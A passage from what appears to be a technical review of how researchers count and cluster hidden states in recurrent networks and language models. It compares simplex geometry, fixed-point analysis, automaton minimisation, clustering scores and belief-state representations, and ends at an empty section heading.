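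*The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) established this approach for more than two classes. One experiment used an artificial language with four words, one giving evidence for each of three classes and one neutral. The correct class for a text was the one with the most evidence words. After training, more than 97 per cent of the variance in the hidden states lay in two dimensions, where the states formed an equilateral triangle. The near-fixed points also filled a triangle. Only two directions at these points had time constants as long as a typical text, and both lay in the plane of the triangle. Networks trained on news articles gave similar but less regular results.

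Two dimensions are enough for three classes because only differences between the scores affect the decision. Evidence counts of (5, 3, 2) and (6, 4, 3) both become (1.67, −0.33, −1.33) after subtracting their mean. In general, N classes require N − 1 dimensions. Aitken and colleagues tested up to ten classes in the artificial language and found that N − 1 dimensions held more than 95 per cent of the variance and that the states formed an approximately regular simplex.

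The states here can rest anywhere on the simplex, including its edges and interior, whereas in neural collapse they occupy only the corners. The counts (5, 3, 2) and (5, 4, 2) give the same class but different positions, and the network has to distinguish them in case more evidence arrives. The triangle is a continuous surface that stores accumulated evidence, with no separate attractor for each class.

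K-means can easily make a continuous spread of points look like separate clusters. For example, three centres can divide an evenly filled triangle into one cluster per corner, and these clusters match the predicted classes perfectly even though there are no gaps between them.

Relationships between the labels change the shape of the surface. For reviews rated from one to five stars, Aitken and colleagues found that a plane accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variance, whereas five unrelated classes would need four dimensions. One direction in the plane roughly tracked whether a word was positive or negative, and the other tracked how strong it was. When two labels could apply independently, the near-fixed points formed a square, with one dimension for each label.

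Strong weight decay flattened the surface further. With four classes of news, the tetrahedron became a square. "Sports" was diagonally opposite "Business" in 26 of 30 runs and opposite "Sci/Tech" in the other four. Words that are evidence for sports tend to be evidence against both of these classes, so the arrangement of the corners reflected the training data.

### How long a state has to stay still

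Aitken and colleagues could not determine whether any points on their surfaces were exactly fixed. For the three news classes, states everywhere on the triangle moved slowly compared with the length of an article, and even more slowly in some patches near the corners. Over a much longer run, states might drift across the triangle and collect in a few places.

Sussillo and Barak observed such a drift in a network of 100 units that had to output the average of its last two input pulses. The network stored the two values on a plane of slow points, which contained only two exact fixed points, one stable and one a saddle. A state on the plane hardly moved during a normal trial of about 30 seconds, but it clearly drifted when they ran the network for 1,000 seconds. For this task, the plane works as a continuous memory even though it contains only one point attractor. Anyone who counts attractors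 should therefore also report the time over which the count holds.

### Seven clusters with three to five attractors

Two studies of intent detection, the task of identifying what a user is asking for, give the clearest comparison of clusters and fixed points. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo trained small recurrent networks on SNIPS, a collection of requests to voice assistants with seven classes of roughly equal size. Their *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) extends this work.

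With seven classes, the simplex result predicts six dimensions. In the 2026 comparison of networks with 20 hidden units, the 95 per cent variance rule gave five for an LSTM and four for both a plain recurrent network and a GRU, a simpler gated network. If the variance were spread equally over six directions, five components would hold only 83 per cent of it, so the rule would give six. A count of four or five is therefore evidence against a regular simplex. Strong weight decay cannot explain the lower counts, because the SNIPS networks had none.

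The evidence for seven groups comes from k-means with k fixed at seven. The average silhouette was 0.57 for the states at all time steps in one 16-unit GRU, and about 0.5 across nine other training configurations and repeats. For the final states, which the output layer uses, it was between 0.72 and 0.83. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues conclude that there are as many clusters as intents. The scores show compact groups at the end of a request, but because k was fixed in advance, they cannot show that seven clusters fit better than six or eight.

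The fixed-point analysis is separate evidence. From more than 25,000 starting states, with zero input and a threshold of q < 10⁻⁸, the search found the following points:

| Network | Hidden units | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

No network had seven stable points. The 16-unit GRU had only three, so at least four of its intents had no stable point of their own, although its final states gave a silhouette score of 0.79 with seven clusters. The 2026 study suggests that attractors can be seen as the centres of regions that represent intents, but its counts rule out a one-to-one match between attractors and intents.

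The 2024 study describes the number of intents as an upper limit on the number of attractors. This limit holds for these four networks but not in general, since Hopfield networks can have spurious attractors.

The attractors may be missing because a request ends before the state has settled. The last few words may push the states into seven groups, which the output layer reads immediately. Another possibility is that the groups lie on a slow surface, as in the news classifiers. The search counts only points that move less than about 0.00014 per step, so it would miss a state moving a hundred times faster. That state would still be practically fixed for the length of the task, because it would travel only about 0.14 during a ten-word request, while the cluster centres in the 16-unit GRU are on average 4.75 from the starting state.

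Continuing to run the network with zero input after the last word would help distinguish these explanations. If the seven groups merged into three within a few steps, they would be stages on the way to the attractors. If they stayed apart for many times the length of a request, a slow surface would be more likely. Displacing the final states would then show in which directions the network reverses the displacement. Neither study reports these tests, and the 2024 study leaves the basins of attraction to future work.

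### Rare classes

The 2026 study also trained a 64-unit GRU on ATIS, a collection of questions about air travel in which almost 74 per cent of the examples belong to one intent, "flight". A simplex for the 16 intents analysed would need 15 dimensions, but nine components held 95 per cent of the variance. Overall accuracy was 93.7 per cent, but the clusters of rare intents were often poor. With the true labels as clusters, the final states for "flight" had an average silhouette of 0.57. For "meal", which had only six training examples, the silhouette was −0.21, and the network classified none of its test examples correctly.

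The classifier sometimes did better on intents with poorer clusters. The intent "aircraft" had a silhouette of −0.13 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.71, while "flight_no" had a silhouette of 0.56 and an F1 score of only 0.40. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues attribute the difference to the output weights, which pointed almost directly at the centre of the "aircraft" states but much less accurately at the centre of the "flight_no" states. Some of these scores are based on very few test examples, with only eight for "flight_no".

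The ATIS evidence concerns only the positions of the states and the output weights. It shows that rare intents can lack a clear cluster, but the study did not search for fixed points in this network, so the results don't establish whether those intents also lack an attractor.

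## Why networks use fewer or more states than the nominal count

A network can use far fewer states than its architecture allows and still use more than its task needs, and these two gaps have different causes. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained a recurrent network of 20 units whose hidden states settled into eight clusters. If each unit were only on or off, the layer could hold 2²⁰ (1,048,576) patterns, and the smallest automaton for the task has five states.

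### Patterns that no input reaches

The architecture's nominal count is finite because a computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) notes that a recurrent network of D units with b bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(bD) states. For 20 units at 32 bits, that is 2⁶⁴⁰ states, or more than 10¹⁹².

A network cannot reach almost any of its nominal states, whatever it has learned. If it starts from a fixed state, it reaches at most one hidden state per string. There are 2,047 binary strings of up to ten symbols, including the empty one, so the 100-unit parity network of van Rossem and Saxe could occupy at most 2,047 of its 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns on its training strings. Using a small share of the nominal states is therefore weak evidence that training has simplified the network. The number of distinct strings in the sample is a more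 useful upper limit on the number of states.

### Histories with the same future

The task's nominal count depends on which histories a network has to keep apart. Two states count as the same if they give the same outputs for every continuation, including the empty one. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (2026) calls such states "predictively equivalent". Strings can be equivalent in the same way. For parity, 1 and 111 are equivalent because appending the same symbols to both always gives the same answer. The smallest automaton has one state for each class of equivalent strings, as *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, also using parity.

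To minimise an automaton by hand, the analyst groups the states by output, then keeps splitting any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol until no group needs splitting. The table shows a four-state automaton that counts ones modulo 4, with two possible sets of accepting states.

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepts if the task is "odd number of ones" | Accepts if the task is "multiple of four ones" |
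|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | no | no |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | yes | no |

For the first task, the initial groups are {0, 2} and {1, 3}. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 moves both members of each group into the other group. Neither group splits, so two states are enough.

For the second task, the initial groups are {0} and {1, 2, 3}. On a 1, state 3 moves to state 0, while states 1 and 2 stay within their group, so state 3 splits off. States 1 and 2 then separate because a 1 takes state 2 to state 3 but state 1 to state 2. The task therefore needs all four states. As a check, the continuation 11 leads from state 2 to acceptance and from state 1 to rejection.

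In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1995), Tiňo, Horne and colleagues applied the same rule to the continuous states of a network. If a network reproduces a minimal automaton exactly, each automaton state corresponds to a region of hidden states that all behave alike. They mapped these regions for a network with two recurrent units and a task with three states. They covered the state space with a grid of hundreds of points per side, ran the network from every point on a set of test strings, and grouped the points that gave the same outputs. This produced three connected regions. One region can contain several separate clusters, so a network can have more clusters than the task has states.

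### Distinctions that the labels do not reward

The training loss depends only on outputs. Keeping two histories apart lowers the loss if their correct labels differ, either immediately or after some continuation in the training data. Only the output layer follows the last hidden layer of a feedforward classifier, so one state per class is enough there. Neural collapse produces exactly one group per class.

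A recurrent network may use fewer states than the nominal count because its training strings are too short to reveal every distinction between states. Suppose the task is to accept strings in which the number of ones is a multiple of four, but no training string has more than three symbols. The only accepted training strings are those without any ones. A two-state automaton that checks whether a 1 has occurred classifies every training string correctly, and the shortest string it misclassifies is 1111. A network could therefore fit all the training labels with two states, although the full task requires four.

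The loss doesn't penalise unnecessary distinctions. A parity network that counts modulo 4 can have the same loss as one with two states. The labels therefore make a low count possible, but something else in training has to remove the extra states.

### Noise and weight penalties

In Oliva and Lago-Fernández's networks, noise and a weight penalty were largely responsible for pushing activations towards −1, 0 or +1. During training, the researchers added random noise to the input of each tanh unit, in proportion to the unit's previous activation. Noise changes a unit's output most when its input is near zero: a shift of 0.5 moves the output from 0 to 0.46. At an input of 3, a downward shift of 0.5 only moves the output from 0.995 to 0.987. Noise therefore affects active units least when their outputs are near +1 or −1. The penalty on the absolute size of the weights instead pushes activations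 towards zero, where the noise disappears.

One network learned Tomita 3, one of a standard set of seven small languages over the letters a and b. The language excludes any string in which an odd-length run of a's is followed by an odd-length run of b's. Only four of the network's 20 units were active, and the rest stayed near zero. Another network, which added two base 4 numbers digit by digit, used six units.

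| Task | On/off patterns of 20 units | Active units | Patterns of the active units | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3 | 1,048,576 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Base 4 addition | 1,048,576 | 6 | 64 | 14 |

Most of the reduction comes from silent units. They lower the number of possible patterns by a factor of 65,536 in the first network and 16,384 in the second. The first network used about half of the patterns its active units could form, and the second used about a fifth.

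Both networks still had redundant clusters. In the Tomita 3 network, three accepting clusters all led to the same cluster on an a, and only to one another on a b or on the separator between strings, so every continuation gives the same result from all three. Minimisation reduced the eight clusters to five states, which form the smallest automaton for the language.

To add numbers, the network only has to remember whether there is a carry from one digit to the next, and only one unit had substantial connections back to the recurrent layer. But the output layer also depends on the hidden state for the current digit of the answer. Two base 4 digits and a carry sum to between 0 and 7, so there are four possible output digits, each with or without a new carry. A machine whose output depends only on its state therefore needs eight states, and the network had 14 clusters.

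The clusters were also stable under noise. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández added random noise to the hidden states and continued to feed in symbols, the states reached the centres of the expected clusters within a few steps. The networks made no errors on strings of a million symbols, although no training string was longer than 100. A standard LSTM began to fail on Tomita 3 after about 300,000 symbols.

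Training that encourages discrete states can produce eight tight clusters, but these may not be typical of ordinary training. In a comparison network without noise, a typical unit's activations covered the whole range from −1 to 1.

### How states merge during training

States can merge without added noise or weight penalties. Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from their parity network throughout training. The automaton had few states at first, because the small initial weights kept the hidden states close together. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once every transition led to an existing state, the network could handle strings of any length, and its error fell to zero even on strings of 10,000 symbols. A count of its states would therefore rise and then fall, so a reported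 count should include the stage of training at which it was made.

One explanation relies on continuity. Suppose two strings require the same output, and the network is right about the first and wrong about the second. Nearby hidden states give similar outputs, so moving the second string's hidden state towards the first's improves the prediction. Gradient descent may do this even though the loss has no term for the distance between states.

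To find out when two states merge, van Rossem and Saxe treated them as vectors that training can move freely and approximated the outputs near them as linear. Let d₀² be the initial squared distance between the states, and s the average squared difference between their initial outputs, divided by d₀². Let Δ² be the average squared difference between their correct outputs, over all continuations in the training data. The final squared distance is then

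d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + cΔ²), where A = d₀² − cs

The constant c grows with the number of continuations and depends on how fast the states and outputs change during training. If the correct outputs always match, Δ is zero, and the states merge when d₀² is less than cs.

For example, let c = 1 and s = 0.1. Two states that agree on all correct outputs and start at squared distance 0.04 end at distance zero. If they start at 0.25, they end at 0.15 and remain separate. Two states that start at 0.04 but whose correct outputs always differ by 1 end at about 0.97. In this model, redundant states can remain separate, but states that the network must distinguish to fit the training data never merge. This matches the experiment, where the two states in each of the 103,460 merged pairs had the same correct outputs for every continuation.

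The model also explains some of the redundant copies. With small initial weights, every step of the network shrinks the distances between states, so the states of long strings start closer together than those of short ones. Pairs that include a short string may start too far apart to merge. Some pairs of longer strings also stayed separate, possibly because they never came close during training. A remaining copy adds nothing to the loss once the predictions are correct.

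Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results for tasks based on random automata and for tanh units. The pattern held only partly in a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction with remainders, where the attention patterns merged during training but the hidden states did not.

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, found that states continued to merge after accuracy had reached 100 per cent. They trained 100-unit networks on the seven Tomita languages and built a tree of string prefixes for each. They then merged two prefixes if the network accepted both or rejected both and the cosine between their hidden states was above a threshold. For six of the languages, the number of states tended to fall with more training, though it sometimes rose suddenly. For Tomita 6, the networks after two and 20 training passes were equally accurate, but extracting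 a correct automaton from the later one took fewer strings. They speculate that growing weights push the units towards their extreme values.

The threshold strongly affects such counts. For Tomita 2, which consists of repetitions of ab, a tree of 28 prefixes gave these results:

| Cosine required | States before minimisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Wrong: accepts only the empty string |
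| 0.6 | 4 | Almost minimal |
| 0.99 | 11 | Correct but redundant; two states after minimisation |

The first automaton has the same number of states as the correct minimal one, so the state count can match the task even when the extracted machine is wrong. Using a strict threshold and then minimising the result is safer than using a loose threshold.

The nominal count itself depends on whether the dead state is included, which is the state the automaton enters once no continuation can make the string acceptable. For Tomita 3, Merrill and Tsilivis leave it out and list four states, while Oliva and Lago-Fernández include it and list five.

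### When networks merge states that the task needs

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, found a different kind of merging across about 500 random languages. For each language, they trained a recurrent network and recorded its hidden states together with the states of the minimal automaton, which had up to 14. They then trained a decoder to predict the automaton state from the hidden state. Linear decoders did as well as nonlinear ones, but neither was very accurate, and accuracy fell as the automata grew.

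Michalenko and colleagues merged automaton states one pair at a time to see which states the decoders confused, each time choosing the pair that gave the highest decoding accuracy. A few merges were usually enough to reach 90 per cent. Merging always makes decoding easier, and accuracy is 100 per cent with a single state, so they compared their merges with random ones and found that theirs gave clearly higher accuracy.

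Many of the merged states had similar roles. In a language of simple email addresses, the first merges joined states that match the same run of letters in different parts of the address. In a language of dates, the merged states tended to represent the same position in the string.

These merges differ from minimisation because a minimal automaton has no equivalent states left. Joining two of its states loses a distinction that matters for some continuation, and the merged automaton accepts additional strings. A network that really uses the merged states must therefore make mistakes, though perhaps only on rare strings. Alternatively, the hidden states may contain the distinction and the decoder may miss it. Even a very flexible decoder never fitted its training data perfectly, which suggests that some of the overlap was real.

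The amount of training data may also matter. Michalenko and colleagues used 1,000 training strings per language. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2024) used 50,000 and found that a linear decoder recovered every automaton state perfectly in 1,235 of 1,350 networks. The studies also differed in their languages and networks, so the number of strings may not be the only reason their results differ.

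### The ambiguity score

Muškardin and colleagues also tested whether clusters match automaton states without using the labels. For each cluster j, let p_qj be the share of its hidden states that belong to automaton state q. With |Q| automaton states, the ambiguity of the cluster is

amb(j) = −Σ_q p_qj log_|Q| p_qj

A cluster scores 0 if all its hidden states belong to one automaton state, and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the automaton states. For an automaton with four states, a cluster split 90 to 10 between two of them scores 0.23, and an even split between two scores 0.5. The overall score is the average of the cluster scores, weighted by cluster size. Muškardin and colleagues call a clustering perfect if this average is 0.

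Several clusters may belong to the same automaton state without raising the ambiguity score. Muškardin and colleagues designed it this way because normalised mutual information can rank a perfect clustering with a few redundant clusters below one that has fewer clusters but mixes states. As with purity, single-point clusters get a perfect score, so the number of clusters has to be reported alongside the ambiguity.

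The experiment covered 59 regular languages, the kind that finite automata can recognise, and the automata for these had up to 12 states. The networks included simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. The analysis kept the 1,350 networks with at least 80 per cent accuracy. It also included 600 networks trained on context-free languages, such as correctly nested brackets, which require memory that can grow with the string. The table shows the number of perfect results, where n is the number of states in the minimal automaton.

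| Method | Regular languages, out of 1,350 | Context-free languages, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decoder, using the labels | 1,235 | 30 to 43 |
| k-means, k = n | 49 | 0 to 9 |
| k-means, k = 6n | 629 | 8 to 15 |
| k-means, k = 8n | 783 | 10 to 16 |
| Mean shift, smallest bandwidth | 1,331 | 66 to 260 |

The ranges in the last column cover three definitions of the true state, because a context-free language has no finite automaton to compare with. Mean shift is a clustering method that moves points towards nearby peaks in density, and a smaller bandwidth gives more clusters.

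### Why copies make k = n fail

K-means, given the correct number of states, recovered them perfectly in fewer than 4 per cent of the networks trained on regular languages, although a linear decoder could read the states perfectly in 91 per cent. Such a difference can arise when a network has several copies of the same state. The latest symbol directly affects a recurrent network's hidden vector, so equivalent strings that end in different symbols can easily produce different vectors. The 15-unit network of 1991 also represented the same grammar node differently depending on the preceding step.

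Suppose a parity network has hidden states at four points, (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1), all equally common. The first coordinate depends on the last symbol, and the second is 0 for Even and 1 for Odd. With k = 2, k-means groups the points by last symbol, because that gives an SSE of 0.25 per state, while grouping by parity gives 2.25. Each cluster is then half Even and half Odd, so the ambiguity is 1, the worst possible. With k = 4, every point has its own cluster and the ambiguity is 0. A linear decoder can separate Even from Odd without extra clusters by drawing a boundary at 0.5 on the second coordinate.

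A larger k also helps when a state's region is elongated or irregular, since several small clusters can cover it without crossing into another state. But too many clusters can make success trivial. With k = 8n there were at most 96 clusters for about 10,000 hidden states, or more than 100 hidden states per cluster on average, so the 783 perfect results show real grouping. Mean shift at the smallest bandwidth produced up to 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 hidden states. Muškardin and colleagues discount its high score because the clusters hardly group anything.

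A large k does not always work. Merrill and Tsilivis used k-means with 20 clusters as a baseline and recovered the correct automaton for six of the Tomita languages. For Tomita 7, the same baseline gave a single state after minimisation and an accuracy of 57 per cent. Changing the clustering algorithm may not help much either. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* tried two density-based methods and found no clear advantage over k-means.

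For regular languages, more accurate networks had less ambiguous clusters, with a correlation of −0.80 between accuracy and ambiguity. For context-free languages, the correlation was −0.01, so better training would probably not have produced clean clusters there. The equivalence rule suggests that this is because some context-free languages have infinitely many states. In the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, adding i b's completes a string of i a's, and no other number of b's does, so every value of i is a separate state. A network may store i as a position along a continuous direction, much as the review classifiers stored evidence, and k-means would then divide that direction at arbitrary points.

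Adding information about the stack, the growing memory that such languages require, made little difference. When Muškardin and colleagues combined each state with either the stack's height or its top symbol, the average ambiguity with the largest k stayed between 0.23 and 0.25, compared with 0.018 for regular languages. They conclude that clustering alone is not a reliable way to simplify a recurrent network, especially for tasks as complex as natural language.

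### Counting states by how often they occur

A plain count gives a cluster that contains half the data the same weight as one that contains ten points. The occupancy-weighted count takes frequency into account. If p_j is the share of hidden states in cluster j, the count is

exp(−Σ_j p_j log p_j)

This is the exponential of the entropy, the same formula as the effective rank but with cluster frequencies in place of variance shares. It equals K when K clusters are equally common.

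Suppose one cluster contains 0.9 of the hidden states and four others contain 0.025 each. The large cluster contributes 0.9 × 0.105 ≈ 0.095 to the entropy, and the four small ones together contribute 4 × 0.025 × 3.689 ≈ 0.369. The total is 0.464, and exp(0.464) ≈ 1.6. The network occupies five clusters, but its hidden states are about as concentrated as they would be with between one and two equally common clusters.

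The weighted count is less sensitive to sample size than the plain count. A state with a share of 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000 independent hidden states. Missing it changes the plain count by one but the weighted count by less than 1 per cent.

A state with a low weight can still be important. One of Oliva and Lago-Fernández's tasks was to recognise strings that start with b and end with a. In a string of a million symbols, the network is in the start state only once, so that state's share is about one in a million. Yet the transition from it determines whether the string can ever be accepted, and merging it with another state could make every later answer wrong.

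The shares also depend on the test inputs. Hidden states that occur only at the end of a grammatical string would have had almost no weight in the 1989 test, which used random strings from Reber's alphabet, but much more in a sample of grammatical strings.

Discarding rare states can be reasonable if the aim is good average prediction. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* finds that a learner can ignore a small fraction of prefixes when the task allows some error. Discarding a rare state is riskier if it handles an unusual but important input, or if the inputs may change. The analyst should therefore report the plain count, the weighted count and the share of each cluster, and run the centre-replacement test separately on the inputs that pass through rare clusters.

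## Clustering the hidden states of language models

A language model predicts the next token of a text, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It has a hidden state for every token at every layer, and PCA and k-means work on these states just as they do on a classifier's. The results are harder to check, because the model can output any of tens of thousands of tokens and nobody has a complete list of the categories it might use internally.

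A language model's output is a probability distribution over all the tokens in its vocabulary. Two contexts rarely give exactly the same distribution, so if two states count as the same only when they give the same predictions for every continuation, nearly every context is a separate state. Any smaller count depends on how much difference the analyst tolerates.

The states also carry many features at once, such as part of speech, topic and language, while k-means assigns each state to a single cluster. Suppose a layer encodes 20 independent yes/no features, equally strong and each along its own direction. PCA would find 20 directions, but the features can combine in 2²⁰ ways, more than a million. The best split into two clusters removes only 5 per cent of the variance, and 2,048 clusters can separate every combination of at most 11 features.

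### Exam questions with known subjects

Some language data come with labels. For *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and looked for peaks in the density of these states. They merged neighbouring peaks unless the dip between them was statistically significant, so they had to set a confidence level but not the number of clusters.

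With five solved examples in the prompt, the hidden states of Llama-3-8B formed roughly 60 to 70 clusters in the first half of its layers and 10 to 20 in the second half. The adjusted Rand index between clusters and subjects reached 0.82. Without examples, the index stayed below 0.27, and the early layers had fewer than 40 clusters. The count therefore depends on the prompt as well as the layer. The examples probably add subject-specific words, so some of the grouping may come from those words.

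### 64 and 2,048 clusters in Qwen2.5-7B

Ordinary text has no subject labels to compare the clusters with. A 2026 experiment used hidden states from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, for nearly 25 million tokens of varied text. It centred them, rescaled them to length one and ran k-means with k = 64 on a random million. It then split every cluster in two, reaching 2,048 clusters after five rounds. Both numbers are powers of two, which suits repeated halving, and no criterion such as the silhouette or BIC was used to choose them.

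Many clusters were easy to interpret. The first level had clusters of nouns, verbs, adjectives and place names. The noun cluster split into physical and abstract things, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Other splits made less sense. For example, the verb cluster split in two with "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides.

Another language model judged the coherence of the clusters. It saw two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters, and had to pick the single-cluster set. It was right about 97 per cent of the time over 500 trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was about 79 per cent for features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each state down into a few active features from a large learned dictionary.

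The comparison favours the clusters because they had far more snippets to choose from. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidates, so its best 20 were the top 0.01 per cent. Each autoencoder feature had only about 39, so its best 20 included many weak examples.

A high score also doesn't show that the clusters are separate, because the judge measures whether states near a centre have something in common. If k-means cut a smooth range of colours into 64 pieces with no gaps between them, 20 shades near the centre of one piece would still look more alike than 20 shades from different pieces.

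A further test replaced the state at the last token of a prompt with one that lay in the direction of a cluster's centre from the overall mean, at the same distance from the mean as the original. After "import java", the model normally continued with a Java package, but with the centre of a cluster for the token "org", it continued with a package whose name starts with "org". In the other example, using the centre of a cluster for sentence-ending full stops made the model start a new sentence in the middle of another.

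Two examples are enough to show that a centre can affect the output, but not to show how often it does or whether 64 centres would preserve the model's predictions in general. The experiment also did not establish whether the same clusters appear with other random seeds or in an untrained model, which are two of the usual controls for clustering.

### Eight or ten regions for steering

Clusters can be useful even if they aren't natural groups. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) used clusters to steer the reasoning of Qwen3 models by adding a vector to the hidden states during generation. They collected points where the model was unsure how to continue, sampled possible next steps, and had a language model judge which ones made progress. They used the difference between the average states of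 good and bad steps as a steering direction.

They then clustered the states at these uncertain points into regions, and clustered the directions within each region. On a new problem, the method finds the region nearest to the current state and adds a randomly chosen one of that region's directions.

To choose k, they measured D(k), the mean distance from each state to its cluster centre, and calculated the gain per added cluster:

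R(k) = (D(j) − D(k)) / (k − j)

where j is the previous number they tried. They stopped when the gain entered a "stable low-gain region". This is a version of the elbow method, and it can find a flattening in data without clusters. It gave ten regions for the 1.7- and 14-billion-parameter models and eight for the 4- and 8-billion ones, with four to eight directions per region. Every chosen number is even, which suggests that the candidates rose in steps of two.

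With steering, the 8-billion-parameter model solved an average of 81.9 per cent of problems at least once in four attempts across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 75.2 per cent without steering and 79.0 per cent for the best rival method. Choosing a direction to suit the current state matters, because performance fell by up to 5 per cent in relative terms when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the regions so that the directions no longer suited the state.

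That result would also be likely if the regions were arbitrary pieces of a continuous cloud, because a direction from a distant piece could still fit poorly. The sensitivity tests varied the layer and the amount of calibration data but not the number of clusters, and no test used a single region. The results support using several regions, but they do not show that eight is better than four or 20, or that the model has eight kinds of reasoning state.

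### Four "semantic attractors"

In *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) propose that a model's hidden states move among attractor basins that correspond to coherent kinds of meaning or syntax. They generated 100-token continuations with six models, reduced the final-layer states with PCA, and ran k-means with k chosen by BIC. The most common number of clusters was four, in 542 of 1,080 runs, and the average silhouette was 0.517.

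A silhouette of this size can easily arise without clusters. If the states lie evenly along a straight line and k-means cuts it into pieces of length 1, a state at distance x from the outer end of an end piece has an average distance of a = x² − x + ½ to its own piece and b = 3/2 − x to the next. The silhouette, 1 − a/b, averages 0.627 over the end piece. An inner piece has a neighbour on each side, which lowers its average to 0.517. The table compares the resulting average for each k with how often that k occurred.

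| k | Runs with this k | Average silhouette of an evenly filled line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 208 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 124 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 542 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 146 | 0.56 |

(The reported runs add up to 1,020, not 1,080.) A line with no gaps scores higher than the average run at every k. This does not rule out clusters, because real hidden states do not lie on a line, and scatter in other directions would lower the score. But the theory assumes that the states follow a smooth path, so the right comparison is a smooth path without clusters.

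None of the paper's three controls removes clusters while keeping the smooth path of the states. The first shuffles the order of the states in time. The silhouette depends only on where the points are, so shuffling should leave it unchanged, apart from random variation in k-means. This makes it hard to explain why the paper found significantly higher silhouettes for the original states. The second control shuffles the pairing between the measures and text quality, which tests whether the two are related but not whether clusters exist. The third replaces the states with independent Gaussian vectors, which removes the smooth path along with any clusters.

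BIC doesn't settle whether the clusters are real either, because it can split a single elongated group into several. Even real clusters might reflect simple differences between tokens, such as punctuation versus nouns, rather than differences in meaning.

The paper also reports no test of whether the states return after a disturbance, so even real clusters might not be attractors. Displacing the final-layer state would be a poor test in a transformer, because that state affects later steps only through the token the model picks. If the token stays the same, the displacement has no effect on later steps, whether or not there is an attractor. A better test would change an earlier layer or a word in the text, then check whether later states return to their previous course. Zhang, Dong and Li call the attractors "phenomenological constructs" that they inferred from the paths.

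### Three hidden causes without three clusters

Even when the number of hidden causes is known, it may not equal the number of clusters. For example, suppose a process has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits a letter, which matches the new state with probability 0.8 and is each of the other letters with probability 0.1. A predictor sees only the letters, so to predict well it has to keep a probability for each hidden state. These probabilities together are its belief.

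If the belief in a state is p, the possible move changes it to 0.05 + 0.85p. The predictor then multiplies the three values by the probabilities of the observed letter and rescales them to sum to one. From equal initial beliefs, this gives:

| Letters so far | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AA | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| AB | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
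| ABC | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the process's state. The 59,049 possible ten-letter strings generally lead to different points. Different beliefs also give different predictions, so a perfect predictor needs an unlimited number of states, even though the process has only three.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process of this kind in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). The possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers used linear regression to find a plane in the 64-dimensional hidden states where the activations reproduced this fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and also appeared in data held out from the regression. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which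 input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

K-means with k = 3 would divide this spread of beliefs into three clusters, as it would the triangle of evidence in news classifiers. Three real clusters can appear if the letters are informative enough. For example, if each letter matched its state 99.9 per cent of the time, every belief would give one state a probability of at least 99 per cent and would lie close to a corner.

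In this process, the next-token probabilities carry the same information as the belief, so the result could just reflect the model's output. A second process, with five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, separates the two because many of its beliefs give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers, so clustering one layer could miss some of the 36 states.

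### Later work on beliefs

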